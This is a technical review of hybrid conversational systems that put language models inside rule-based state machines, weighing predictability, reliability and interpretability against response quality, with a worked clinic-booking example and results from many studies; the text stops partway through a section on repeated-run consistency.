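# Language models inside rule-based state machines: what the structure adds in predictability and what it costs in response quality

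## How a state machine and a language model share a conversation

A state machine is always in one of a fixed set of phases, and its rules determine which phases can come next. Engineers have long built conversational software this way. An automated travel line, for example, asks for a destination, then a date, then a time, while ordinary program code keeps track of which question the caller has reached. A large language model is a program, trained on a vast amount of text, that takes the conversation so far and produces a continuation, so it can interpret almost any wording and write a fresh reply. In a hybrid design, the state machine sets the phase of the dialogue, and the language model does some or all of the interpreting and writing.

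Each phase of the conversation is a state with its own instructions for the model, permitted tools (such as a calendar lookup) and exit conditions. A transition check decides whether the dialogue may leave a state. If the user's answer fails this check, the system asks a follow-up question, called a re-prompt. Researchers often compare hybrids with one of two simpler designs. A scripted bot sends only prewritten messages. A freely prompted model runs the conversation from its written instructions (its prompt) alone, with no code enforcing phases. A prompt that contains every step and branch of a procedure at once is called a whole-procedure prompt.

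*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines its machine as a set of states S, a starting state, some final states, and a transition function δ: S × Γ* → S, which takes the current state and the record of all messages so far, Γ*, and returns the next state. A classical automaton reads one symbol at a time from a finite alphabet, so it cannot directly handle conversation, where people describe the same problem in very different words. *DFA-RAG* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one customer who complains that a battery drains fast and another who asks why a phone lasts only an hour. Its system uses a language model to turn each message into short tags such as "issues" and "battery", which an automaton can then follow. Constraining a model's output word by word to a formal grammar is a different technique, which controls the form of a single reply and not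 the phase of the dialogue.

Finite-state dialogue software is much older than the language models now attached to it. *A Robust and Efficient Three-Layered Dialogue Component* (Alexandersson, Maier and Reithinger, 1994) describes a module of the German translation project VERBMOBIL in which a finite-state machine checked whether two people arranging a meeting kept to the expected order of greeting, proposing, accepting and refusing. The machine tracked the conversation but did not steer it. Later toolkits let developers build machines that did, and *Modelling spoken dialogues with state transition diagrams* (McTear, 1998) reports on projects in which developers built telephone dialogues by linking boxes on a screen. By 2002, according to McTear's survey *Spoken Dialogue Technology*, most commercial spoken dialogue systems used finite-state control. Systems that combined state machines with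 language models appeared around 2024. They included StateFlow for database and command-line tasks, DFA-RAG for customer service, and the script-driven "AI Therapist" in *Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents* (Wasenmüller, Hilbert and Benzmüller, 2024). *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for running engineering simulations, takes its state machine from StateFlow.

### Why designers combine them

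Older finite-state systems worked poorly when callers gave more information than the question asked for. In McTear's example, a travel line asks for a destination and the caller also gives a departure time. A finite-state system ignores the time and asks for it later. Designers can try to force shorter answers, or they can add questions and transitions for everything a caller might say, but the network then soon becomes too large to manage. One train-timetable system had about 1,000 questions, almost any of which could follow almost any other, and a finite-state version would have needed tens of thousands of transitions. A language model removes much of this work because it can pick out the departure time wherever it occurs in the answer.

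Wasenmüller and colleagues used a state machine because they wanted a therapy system that follows rules written by experts and leaves a path that a clinician can inspect afterwards. They argue that language models on their own provide neither. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) add two practical reasons in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*. Models follow instructions less well when given more of them at once. They also tend to agree with users, so a model whose single prompt asks it both to comfort a user and to challenge the user's beliefs tends to comfort rather than challenge. Their chatbot therefore shows the model only the instructions for the current phase.

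Some measurements support the worry about drift. In *StateWise* (2026), the small open model Llama-3.1-8B kept 89% of the constraints in force at its first turn and 65% of those in force at its eighth. It performed worse when asked to write down the current constraints before each answer, and its list matched the true one 0.3% of the time. This is a good reason to keep the record in code, at least with a model of that size. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found that seven models varied widely in how well they kept fixed constraints under pressure, and it questions the usual assumption that models drift because they forget. If forgetting is not the cause, fresh instructions in each state may help less than designers hope, but limits enforced in code on what the system can do would still hold.

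### A clinic appointment in four states

An invented example shows the division of labour. A clinic wants a chatbot to book appointments, and its developers write down four states.

| State | The model's instructions | Tools available | The dialogue may leave when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Find out why the patient wants to come | None | The visit type is a check-up, a vaccination or a new problem |
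| Time | Offer free slots and settle on one | Calendar lookup | The chosen slot is on the list from the calendar |
| Details | Get name and date of birth | Patient-record lookup | The lookup returns exactly one patient |
| Confirm | Read the booking back | Booking function | The patient presses Yes (book and end) or No (return to Time) |

A patient types that her knee has hurt since the weekend and that she would like to come on Thursday morning, because she works afternoons. The code starts in Reason and calls the model only to turn the message into fields. The model returns "new problem", "Thursday" and "morning". The code finds "new problem" among the three visit types and moves to Time. It also stores the day, which the 1990s travel line would have discarded. It then queries the calendar, gets 9:20 and 10:40, and adds both to the instructions for Time. A second call to the model produces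 the reply the patient sees, which mentions her knee, offers the two openings and asks which one suits her.

The patient asks whether the clinic has parking. She doesn't name a slot, so the code stays in the Time state. The model's reply depends on the developers' instructions. If they included the parking information and allowed side questions, the model writes that there are spaces behind the building and returns to the choice of slot. If they restricted it to discussing appointment times, it repeats the two times, and the patient has reason to think that nobody is listening.

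She writes "the later one". The model resolves this to 10:40, the code checks that 10:40 is on the calendar's list, and the dialogue moves to Details. She gives her name but no date of birth. The lookup needs both, so the code stays in Details and the model writes a message requesting her date of birth. Once she supplies it, the lookup returns one patient and the code moves to Confirm. The model writes out the booking, she presses Yes, and the code calls the booking function.

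The code fixed the order of the states, the tools available in each, and the conditions for leaving it. The model interpreted the patient's free-form replies and wrote every message. The patient could not have booked a slot before Confirm, whatever they typed, because no earlier state offers the booking function. But the code does not control the wording, so the model could still have written in Time that the appointment was booked when it was not. It could also have read "the later one" as 9:20, and the code would have accepted that because 9:20 is also on the list. The read-back in Confirm is meant to catch such a mistake.

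### Who makes the transition check

At the clinic, code handled three of the checks and a button handled the last. Published systems differ a good deal in how they make these checks, and the choice affects how predictable a conversation is.

In the simplest arrangement, a timer moves the conversation from one stage to the next. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) reports an experiment that used this arrangement with 400 people in the United States. Half of them talked with GPT-4.1 about intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong, and the other half had an unrelated conversation of matched length. The humility dialogue had three stages of 240 seconds each, timed by the user interface. Participants first explained the idea in their own words, then applied it to given scenarios and analysed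 their responses, and finally invented and defended examples of their own. The interface sent the current stage and the conversation history to the server, which added that stage's instructions before the history and called the model. A base prompt common to all three stages asked for replies of roughly 20 to 40 words, each with exactly one open question.

The model wrote every message in that dialogue but did not control the stages. When the time ran out, participants could move on or keep talking, so the timer set only a minimum length for each stage. This kind of check is predictable, but it does not depend on whether the participant has understood anything.

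Code can move the conversation to its next state when the user picks a menu option, as it does in some states of the reflection chatbot for a robot-building camp described in *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (Sharma, Sha and colleagues, 2026). Code can also read the output of a tool. In the loan procedure in *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), it selects the next step when a field marks the risk level as acceptable. The database system built by Wu and colleagues moved to an error state whenever a command returned an error message, and to a verification state after a successful query. They recommend asking a language model only where the history is too irregular for code to match in this way.

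Open conversation is irregular in this way, and many hybrids use a model to decide when to move to the next phase. *Structure Matters* (Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate prompt to judge whether a therapy user has said enough to move on. In *Tinker Tales* (2026), a storytelling system for children, the model that talks to the child also emits a marker when a phase is complete. Menzel and colleagues' breakup chatbot, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, moves through four phases mainly by counting turns, up to a limit of 18. Alongside each reply, a second call to the model also checks the last three exchanges against five yes-or-no milestones. The conversation cannot pass the second phase until the model has met one of these milestones by identifying a core limiting belief, such as "I'm not good enough".

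A check made by a model can itself be wrong, and Wasenmüller and colleagues measured how often. Their therapy script had eight sections, with plain-language rules about which section could follow which. They ran 100 conversations between gpt-4o-mini and simulated patients played by another language model. In half of the conversations, a single model call did everything. In the other half, separate calls judged whether a section was complete, picked the next section and wrote the reply. The single call picked an allowed section 87% of the time, and the separate calls 94%. But the first reply after a change of section made sense in context in 88% of cases with separate calls, compared with 97% with the single call, according to a stronger model that graded the transcripts.

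Over 80% of the forbidden moves went straight from the choice of an exercise to the goodbye, typically after the simulated patient had turned down every exercise or asked to stop. A human therapist might well have done the same. The script did not include this move, but its rules were text for a model to interpret, so the code did not prevent it. The model dates from 2024 and the percentages would probably be different today, but this design still lets a model determine the order of the conversation.

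### How much the model writes

At one end, the model writes none of the messages, though it may still interpret the user's. For example, the clinic could use a model to sort the patient's complaint into a visit type and then send a sentence that the staff wrote. The robot-camp chatbot is in the middle. Its designers wrote the main questions, and the model writes only follow-ups to open answers that it classifies as lacking detail or off topic. At the other end, as in the humility and breakup dialogues, the model writes every message.

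The model's share of the conversation can also vary from state to state. *A Low-Code Approach for the Automatic Personalization of Conversational Agents* (2026) sketches a gym assistant that gives fixed replies about training plans and nutrition and uses a model for all other questions. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) varies the model's share experimentally across five versions, which range from two fixed questions to a scripted guide with generated suggestions and feedback.

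How much the model writes does not determine who makes the check. In the humility dialogue, the model does all the writing but has no influence on the transitions. The model in the robot-camp chatbot writes far less, but it gives a yes-or-no judgment on open answers.

### Four properties to measure separately

Descriptions of hybrid systems tend to conflate several desirable properties. Predictability is how well someone can foresee the course of a conversation from the design and the user's input. One could test it directly by giving a person the state diagram and the user's messages, asking for the expected sequence of states, and counting how often the system follows it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the word to mean whether a system's stated confidence matches its success rate.

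Their measure of trajectory consistency comes closer. It is a measure of run-to-run consistency, or how similar the results are when the same input is given repeatedly. For each pair of runs, one counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other and divides by the length of the longer sequence. The score is 1 minus the average over all pairs. If the clinic bot goes through Reason, Time, Details, Confirm on one run and Reason, Details, Time, Confirm on the next, two substitutions in four steps give a consistency of 0.5. A high score does not prove predictability, since a bot that skipped Details every time would be perfectly consistent and would still surprise its developers.

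Reliability is how dependably the system does its job over repeated attempts and when something goes wrong. It includes adherence, which is how closely a conversation follows the prescribed steps and their order. Rabanser and colleagues propose measuring outcome consistency across repeated attempts as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a given task. Ten successes in ten runs score 1, nine score 0.64 and five score 0. Ten failures also score 1, so the score should be reported with the success rate. To measure how well a system handles disturbances, such as a calendar that times out or a patient who rephrases a request, they divide the success rate under the disturbance by the normal success rate and cap the ratio at 1.

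Interpretability is how well a person can work out from the logs why the system did what it did. One could measure it by giving reviewers the logs, asking which rule caused each change of state, and scoring their answers and the time they took. A log entry fully explains a change of state if it records that the calendar returned no free slots, but not if it records that a model judged the section complete, because the model's reason is missing.

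Response quality is how relevant, accurate, natural and responsive to the user the replies are. Users can rate it after a conversation, experts can grade transcripts, and another language model can grade them at scale, though its standards may differ from people's. Response quality can vary independently of the other three properties. The clinic bot that answers the parking question by repeating its two appointment times gives a poor reply, even though it has stayed in the right state, would do the same on every run, and leaves a log that anyone can follow.

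## What the design can guarantee in theory, and where it should cost quality

Before a patient writes to the clinic's chatbot, nobody knows which states the conversation will pass through or what words the bot will use. Information theory measures such uncertainty as entropy, written H and counted in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The total splits into two parts:

H(path, text) = H(path) + H(text | path)

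The path is the sequence of states, and H(text | path) is the uncertainty about the wording that remains once the path is known. The equation holds for any conversational system, but it is useful here because a state machine affects almost only the path.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a freely prompted model is equally likely to take the clinic's four steps in any of the 24 possible orders. The uncertainty about the path is then log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, and a state machine that permits only one order reduces it to zero. Suppose also that the bot writes four replies of 30 words each, and that each word is as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely ones, which is 2 bits. The wording then contributes 240 bits, so fixing the order removes about 2% of the total uncertainty. Instructions specific to each state will also narrow the choice of words a little, but most of the 240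 bits remain. The order determines whether the bot consults the calendar before it books, however, while much of the remaining uncertainty is between phrasings such as "I have two openings" and "two times are free".

A good path also depends on the patient, since pressing No in Confirm should lead back to Time. The fair test of a design is therefore how uncertain the path remains once the patient's messages are known. If buttons and code make all the checks, no uncertainty remains. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also warns that adding up the entropies of a system's own actions does not give the entropy of the whole run, because the history behind each action also contains unpredictable results from tools and the environment. In a dialogue, much of that unpredictability comes from the user.

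The same paper points out that a low-entropy step can be confidently wrong, and that high entropy may only reflect a choice among equally good actions. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) notes that a wide range of paths may even be desirable in open-ended tasks. This applies more to a therapy session, which is partly open-ended, than to booking an appointment.

### What a developer can prove from the transition table

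Developers can establish some properties of a hybrid without running the language model by using model checking, which tests whether a formal description of a system satisfies a stated rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes versions of this method that treat the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle", a component that might return any answer. If the rule holds for every possible answer, it holds however badly the model performs.

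| Property | How to check it | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| No forbidden jump | List the moves in the table, since the code can make no others | Reason never leads straight to Confirm |
| A required step comes before the end | Delete that state and search again from the start | Without Details, no route reaches the booking function |
| No dead end | From every reachable state, search for a route to an exit | Every state can still lead to a finished booking |
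| Bounded length | Cap re-prompts and repeats, then count the longest route | At most 21 exchanges, under the caps described below |

The bound on length needs more care than the other properties. A conversation may never reach an exit even though a route to one exists, for example if a patient keeps asking about parking and the bot keeps returning to the choice of slot. If the clinic allows two re-prompts in each state, each state takes at most three exchanges, and one pass through four states takes at most 12. If the patient may press No once, repeating Time, Details and Confirm adds at most nine, for a total of 21. The developers must also decide what happens when a patient reaches a limit. Moving the patient on without a date of birth would keep the conversation short but break the guarantee about required information, so it is safer to transfer the patient to the receptionist.

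*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates checks of this kind for workflows built with four popular toolkits. In one example, a developer adds a state for drafting replies to routine emails and forgets to connect it to the state that sends them. Testing reveals the mistake only if somebody tries a routine email, whereas a search of the graph finds it at once. The tool also checks rules about order and timing, such as a requirement to anonymise personal data within three steps of fetching it. On 18 workflows, it found structural defects in five and a missing human approval step in ten. The researchers wrote these workflows themselves and included known mistakes, so the results show that the method works on realistic graphs but not how common such defects are. Checking the structure of a graph with 5,000 nodes took about a tenth of a second.

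The tool treats every conditional branch as possible, so it may flag a route that no real conversation could take. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The proof also depends on an accurate graph. For one toolkit, the software recognised human approval steps by looking for "human" in their names, so it could misclassify an approval step with a different name as a model call.

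None of these checks can establish that a reply is true, kind or relevant, and Xavier and colleagues explicitly exclude truthfulness. For example, telling the user that the appointment is booked before it actually is would not violate any of the properties above.

In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to go further with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their structural layer needs no assumption about the model. The semantic layer sets conditions that must hold before and after each step, and assumes that a model which starts from the right conditions can produce the right result. In the clinic, one would assume that Reason yields the correct visit type and then prove that every later state receives what it needs. The proof can reveal missing information, but it can't show that the model understood the patient. After a run, the system checks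 the log to see whether the assumption held. If a condition can only be stated in ordinary language, as "the reply was kind" would be, another language model judges whether it was met.

### When a model makes the transition check

Proofs about permitted moves still hold when a model chooses the next state, as long as code restricts it to a list of permitted states. The model may choose the wrong state from the list, but it can't move to a forbidden one. Wasenmüller and colleagues' therapy script lacked this protection.

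A conversation can often go wrong even when each check is usually right. If it contains k checks, each right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the whole path is right with probability p^k. For ten checks at 95% accuracy, that is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so about four conversations in ten contain at least one error. At 99% accuracy, the probability rises to about 0.90.

This calculation depends heavily on whether errors are independent. With ten checks at an average accuracy of 95%, the share of fully correct paths could range from 50%, if no two errors fall in the same conversation, to 95%, if all the errors fall in the same few conversations. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a similar point about errors within generated text, where the compounding formula is tight if errors are independent and loose otherwise.

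Some evidence suggests that errors do cluster. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. It estimates from manual analysis that about 20% of failures on a test of general assistants, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a household test resembled this pattern. If transition checks behave the same way, p^k will underestimate how many conversations go entirely right, and the rest will contain repeated errors.

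Checks also differ in difficulty. If the therapy system's 94% rate of permitted choices applied to every change of section, about 65% of conversations with seven changes would follow a fully permitted path. But most of its forbidden moves were the same early jump to the goodbye, so fixing that transition would help more than making every check slightly better.

Some errors also do more harm than others. A check that wrongly holds the user back causes a needless re-prompt, which is annoying but recoverable, while one that lets the user go too early may lose information that no later state requests. The robot-camp chatbot also makes errors when it judges open answers, and a wrong verdict of "not enough detail" makes a child answer again.

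Code can check a typed value, which is a value in a fixed form such as a date or an item from a list. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a memory reading exceeds 0.9, a condition with only one interpretation. The clinic's code can likewise test whether 10:40 is on the calendar's list and get the answer right every time. The check catches impossible values and logs the value, but it can still miss mistakes of interpretation.

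Replacing the model's judgment in a check with a button or a tool result is often the easiest improvement. If seven of ten checks depend only on buttons and tools, three remain that the model can get wrong. At 95% accuracy per check, it gets all three right about 86% of the time (0.95^3). To match that with ten model-made checks, a developer would have to raise the accuracy of each to about 98.5%.

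### Should control flow ever be sampled?

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that a model should not run the control flow, which is the order of steps, the number of repetitions and the decision to stop. They distinguish looping, branching and sequencing, which programming languages execute correctly every time, from tasks with no single correct output, such as summarising a document or interpreting a request, where models are useful. Because a model samples its output from a probability distribution, letting it decide what to do next introduces a chance of error into work that had none.

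A program that has to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report can visit all eight with a three-line loop. A model that chooses what to fetch next may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. Better prompts and stronger models make an error at each step less likely but still possible, so errors still accumulate on a long enough task. Forcing the model to answer in a fixed format doesn't solve the problem either, because a well-formed answer can name the wrong step.

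Experiments in which models execute a state machine by themselves give this some support. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025), performance collapsed when a prompt contained two successive actions instead of one. It recovered considerably when the models could reason in writing and record the state after the first action, which suggests that they had struggled partly because they had nowhere to keep the intermediate state.

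For a clinic, though, the lack of a guarantee may matter little. A model that chose the next step correctly 99.99% of the time would get every choice right in 99.9% of ten-step conversations, and a receptionist's error rate is probably worse. Qi and colleagues are right that this is not a guarantee, and the difference is serious for a task that has a million steps or moves money.

The argument is harder to apply to conversation, because many branches depend on what somebody means. No loop can determine whether a therapy patient has said enough about a painful memory. Qi and colleagues' design allows for this by letting a program query the model for the next stage and branch on the answer. They write that the model "cannot alter the program's execution path", but here that can only mean that it can't leave the set of branches the programmer wrote. The choice among those branches is still a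 sample, so p^k still applies to it. Hybrids such as the breakup chatbot, where code counts the turns and a model judges the milestones, fit this weaker version of the principle but not the stronger one, in which the model has no influence on the path. The weaker version also allows bad routing. In *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026), model calls chose among branches in a coded graph, and some conversations skipped phases or went round in loops.

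The paper's main measurement comes from computer use. Its agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps in three parts of OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer. The public leaderboard's agent, using the same model, scored 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The gain is large, but the two agents may differ in more than what controls the loop, and the test involves no conversation. Qi and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with a known structure and accept that open-ended exploration may go better when the model controls the loop. Many conversations combine known structure with open-ended exploration, such as an intake interview with a fixed list of topics and unpredictable answers.

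### Why a narrower prompt should make replies worse

A model that sees only one state's instructions has less information than a model prompted with the whole procedure. In the clinic's Time state, a patient might ask what details she will need to provide. The answer is in the instructions for the Details state, which the model doesn't have, so it must guess or postpone answering.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, prove a general form of this point. They compare one model that has the full context C with several model calls that pass along messages M derived from C. If Y is the correct answer, the data processing inequality states that

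I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The proof that errors can't increase is simple. Anyone who has C can produce M from it and then answer exactly as the person with only M would have answered. The best possible responder with C therefore makes no more errors than the best possible responder with M.

The result applies to hybrids by analogy if C is the whole procedure plus the conversation and M is the prompt that code assembles for the current state. It shows that narrowing the prompt can't help an ideal responder, though it may not hurt one either. If the patient picks a slot, the Time state's instructions contain everything the reply needs and the loss is zero. A loss should appear when people ask side questions, answer a later question early or change their minds. Many hybrids keep the full conversation in the prompt and hide only the other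 states' instructions, which limits what the model can miss.

Tran and Kiela's experiments weakly support the same conclusion. With 500 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning, a single call answered 39.0% of multi-step factual questions correctly, averaged over four models and two question sets, and a chain of calls passing messages answered 37.6%. With 100 tokens, the chain did better, but Tran and Kiela note that neither approach produced useful reasoning at that length.

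Real models are not ideal responders, and Tran and Kiela account for this. A model may use a long context poorly, as if it were reading a damaged copy of C. The inequality does not rank a damaged copy of C against a clean, short M, so the short prompt can produce better responses. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that length by itself reduced performance on five models and four tasks, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the researchers had removed every distraction. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models tested at both lengths were less accurate with 128,000 tokens of context than with 32,000, with a median loss of 10.4 percentage points.

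Those contexts are far longer than most procedures. The largest whole-procedure prompt that Dennis and colleagues tested described an insurance process with 55 steps, and its conversations used roughly 7,000 tokens per call. Results at 128,000 tokens are weak evidence about how a model performs at that length.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) reports a pilot at shorter lengths that measured arithmetic errors and formatting failures separately. The pilot gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, the same 100 arithmetic problems after increasing amounts of irrelevant text, with an instruction at the very top of the prompt specifying the form of the final line. The arithmetic error rate stayed between 3.5% and 6% at every length up to 63,000 tokens. The share of replies without the required line rose from 0% with almost no added text to 5% at 8,000 tokens and 25.5% at 63,000.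 In 47 of the 51 formatting failures at 63,000 tokens, the number was still correct, so the model could do the arithmetic but had stopped following the distant instruction. A state machine that inserts the current instructions at each turn might prevent this kind of failure. Anchan and Sen predict that repeating the instruction beside the question would help, but they did not test it.

They also work out when fresh, short contexts should beat one long context. Their measure of loss is −log(success probability), so the losses of successive steps add up, on the stated assumption that steps fail independently. A single model pays more at each step as its context grows. A chain of fresh calls avoids that but pays a cost h at each handover, because a summary of s tokens omits something. If each step adds k tokens and each token of context adds λ to the loss, a handover after every step pays off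 once the number of steps exceeds

2(h + λs) / (λk)

In their illustration, h is 0.02, s is 300, k is 400 and λ is 0.000005. The formula gives 21.5, so fresh calls do better from the 22nd step. Chat messages are shorter than the example's ledger entries, and if k is 100 with everything else unchanged, the threshold rises to 86 exchanges, which is longer than nearly any clinic booking. Fresh calls never do better if λ is zero.

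On a bookkeeping task, Anchan and Sen measured the losses from handovers and from prompt length separately, and predicted that handing over every five steps would start to outperform a whole-procedure prompt at 10 steps. It did so at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they tested nothing shorter, so the crossing point is unconfirmed. A hybrid that keeps the whole conversation in its prompt falls in between, since it loses less at a handover but also gains less from shortening the prompt. On these figures, a short procedure and a model that handles length well both favour the whole-procedure prompt.

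### What happens when the user changes an answer

Users' changes of mind add to the difficulty caused by length. If a patient first asks for Thursday and then prefers Friday, both days remain in the conversation, and the model has to act on the right one. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied this problem in eight models from four families, using two standard collections of dialogues about tasks such as booking hotels. They trained simple classifiers to read information from the models' internal activity. Just before a model acted, the classifiers could tell fairly well which fields were in use, such as area or price, but they recovered the exact values only 18–31% of the time, compared with 96–99% at the place where the user had stated them.

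After a user changed a value, the classifiers could still identify the old one where it first occurred. Their accuracy across 304 such changes was 87–90%, compared with 50% for guessing. To test whether the old mention affected behaviour, Dokme and Heck built 214 pairs of dialogues that differed only in whether the final message kept the first value or replaced it. They then blocked the model's access to the first mention. On average, this reduced the model's support for that value by 14.7 units of log-probability when the value was current and by 6.3 when it was out of date, so the old mention still had some influence after the change, but less. When a model had used an outdated value, blocking the old mention corrected 17 of 28 errors for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 47 of 121 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Blocking unrelated text corrected only 7–11% of errors.

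Dokme and Heck also built a controller that edits the model's database query before it runs. A classifier estimates which fields should be active. The controller adds a missing field if the estimate exceeds 0.70 and proposes deleting one if it falls below 0.50, unless the user's words still support that field. Fixed rules take the value from the latest relevant user message, and a final check rejects invalid queries. They tested the controller on five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with 1,000 simulated goals for each.

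| Method | Queries exactly right | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | .318 | .272 |
| Model writes out the full state first, no examples | .353 | .328 |
| Model writes out the full state first, ten examples | .393 | .363 |
| Controller | .621 | .371 |
| Queries built from the true current state | .983 | .423 |

The controller nearly doubled query accuracy and left 96.5% of already correct queries intact, compared with only about half when the model wrote out the state first. These results support having code manage values that can change. Task completion improved less. Even with queries built from the true state, the success rate was only 42%, so most of the remaining failures had other causes. Larger models may need the controller less. In a separate test of choosing between an old and a new value, the share of pairs that models got entirely right ranged from 3% for the 7-billion-parameter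 Qwen model to 72% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

Keeping a written record can make a model perform worse. *StateWise* tested an untrained Llama-3.1-8B on 240 conversations in which users added, changed and withdrew formatting rules. Keeping its own record cut the share of active rules the model followed from 79% to 59%, and the share of conversations it handled without any error from 27.5% to 8.8%. A written state modestly improved results in Dokme and Heck's experiment, perhaps because the prompt listed the possible fields, which the StateWise task did not, and because code turned the record into a query.

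A record compiled by code worked better. On a different set of 300 conversations, giving the same model an accurate list of the rules in force raised the share of error-free conversations from 29% to 39%. The model obeyed withdrawn rules 15% of the time when the list omitted them, but 38% of the time when the list included them under a heading with an instruction not to follow them. A state's instructions should therefore omit an abandoned request, at least for a model of this size.

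After the first stages of training to maintain the record, the model wrote it correctly on 92% of turns in familiar kinds of conversation, but obeyed withdrawn rules about twice as often as before training. A further stage trained the model to prefer replies that respected the withdrawal. It then obeyed withdrawn rules less often than it had before any of this training, though its record was no more accurate.

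## Repeated-run tests: does the structure make behaviour more consistent?

The simplest tests of run-to-run consistency repeat each task and count the successes. Single-run success is the share of attempts that succeed. Success on all k runs, usually written pass^k, is the share of tasks that the system solves in all k attempts. If a system solves a task 60% of the time and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding on every run is about 22% for three runs (0.6³) and about 0.6% for ten.

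*ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that this formula holds only if runs are independent. An average over many tasks also does not show how success is spread among them. A system that has a 60% chance of solving each task will solve about 22% of them on all three runs. Another system with the same average might always solve 60% of the tasks and never solve the rest, so it would solve 60% on all three runs. The second system is easier to work with because its developers can learn which tasks not to give it.

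Current models differ a good deal in how consistently they complete the same task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models without a state machine, running each model 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking, in conversation with a simulated user. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of tasks on all 20 runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them on all 20 runs. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 57.4% of attempts but solved only 17.6% of tasks on all 20 runs. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. A state machine therefore has much more room to improve consistency in some models than in others.

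### Changing only who controls the order

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compared two versions of a system that translated programs from COBOL, an old business programming language, into Python. The versions used the same models, prompts, tools, settings and source programs, and differed only in whether code or the model controlled the workflow. In the first, code applied the model's edits and ran the validation and test stages in a fixed order, with fixed rules for retries. In the second, the model chose the tools and their order, and decided when to retry or stop.

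| Model | Who controls the order | Average accuracy | Fully successful runs | Average accuracy in the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | .966 | .902 | .953 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | .964 | .918 | .949 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | .969 | .910 | .956 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | .964 | .937 | .951 |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Code | .961 | .872 | .943 |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Model | .958 | .906 | .934 |

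Accuracy here is the share of test inputs for which the translated program gave the same output as the original. A run was fully successful only if the program ran without errors and passed every test. Code control had higher accuracy, both on average and in the worst runs, but always by less than one percentage point. Fully successful runs were 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points more common under model control, but the failures that did occur were more serious.

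Lwin and Kumar conclude that code control reduces variation between runs, but their figures support this only weakly. With Grok-Code-Fast-1, the gap between the average and the worst tenth was 1.8 points under code control and 2.4 under model control. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it was 1.3 points under both. They do not state how many times they ran each program or give confidence intervals. For the final test run, they report totals of 154 failed checks under code control and 174 under model control, out of 9,346. Their counts for the separate modules add up to 201 and 208 instead, but the difference between the two kinds of control is small in both sets of figures.

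The two versions differed most clearly in token use. On the more complex modules, the model-controlled version used about 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, while the code-controlled version used 400,000 to 700,000.

The cost result probably applies to conversation better than the accuracy result does, since a hybrid also avoids using a model to decide what to do next. The accuracy result depended on tests that a computer could run after each stage. The clinic has such a test for an appointment slot, but not for whether a patient has explained the problem fully. Lwin and Kumar expect a fixed order to help less where such tests are weak. The lower rate of full success might also apply to conversation, because a fixed sequence cannot attempt a repair that its designers did not foresee.

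### What counts as the same behaviour

A stricter test compares the whole record of each run. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) had two small open models calculate expected losses on 12 loans and classify ten contract clauses. Each task had four steps in a fixed order. In the first version, the model ran freely. The second added a finite-state controller, allowed one tool in each state, checked each tool's output and limited retries. Dhage ran every combination 100 times and counted the share of runs whose record exactly matched the most common one.

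| Task and model | Free model | State machine | State machine and plan check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | .91 | .93 | .98 |
| Contract, Qwen-2.5-7B | .79 | .68 | 1.00 |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | .42 | .55 | 1.00 |
| Contract, Gemma-3-27B | .56 | .38 | 1.00 |

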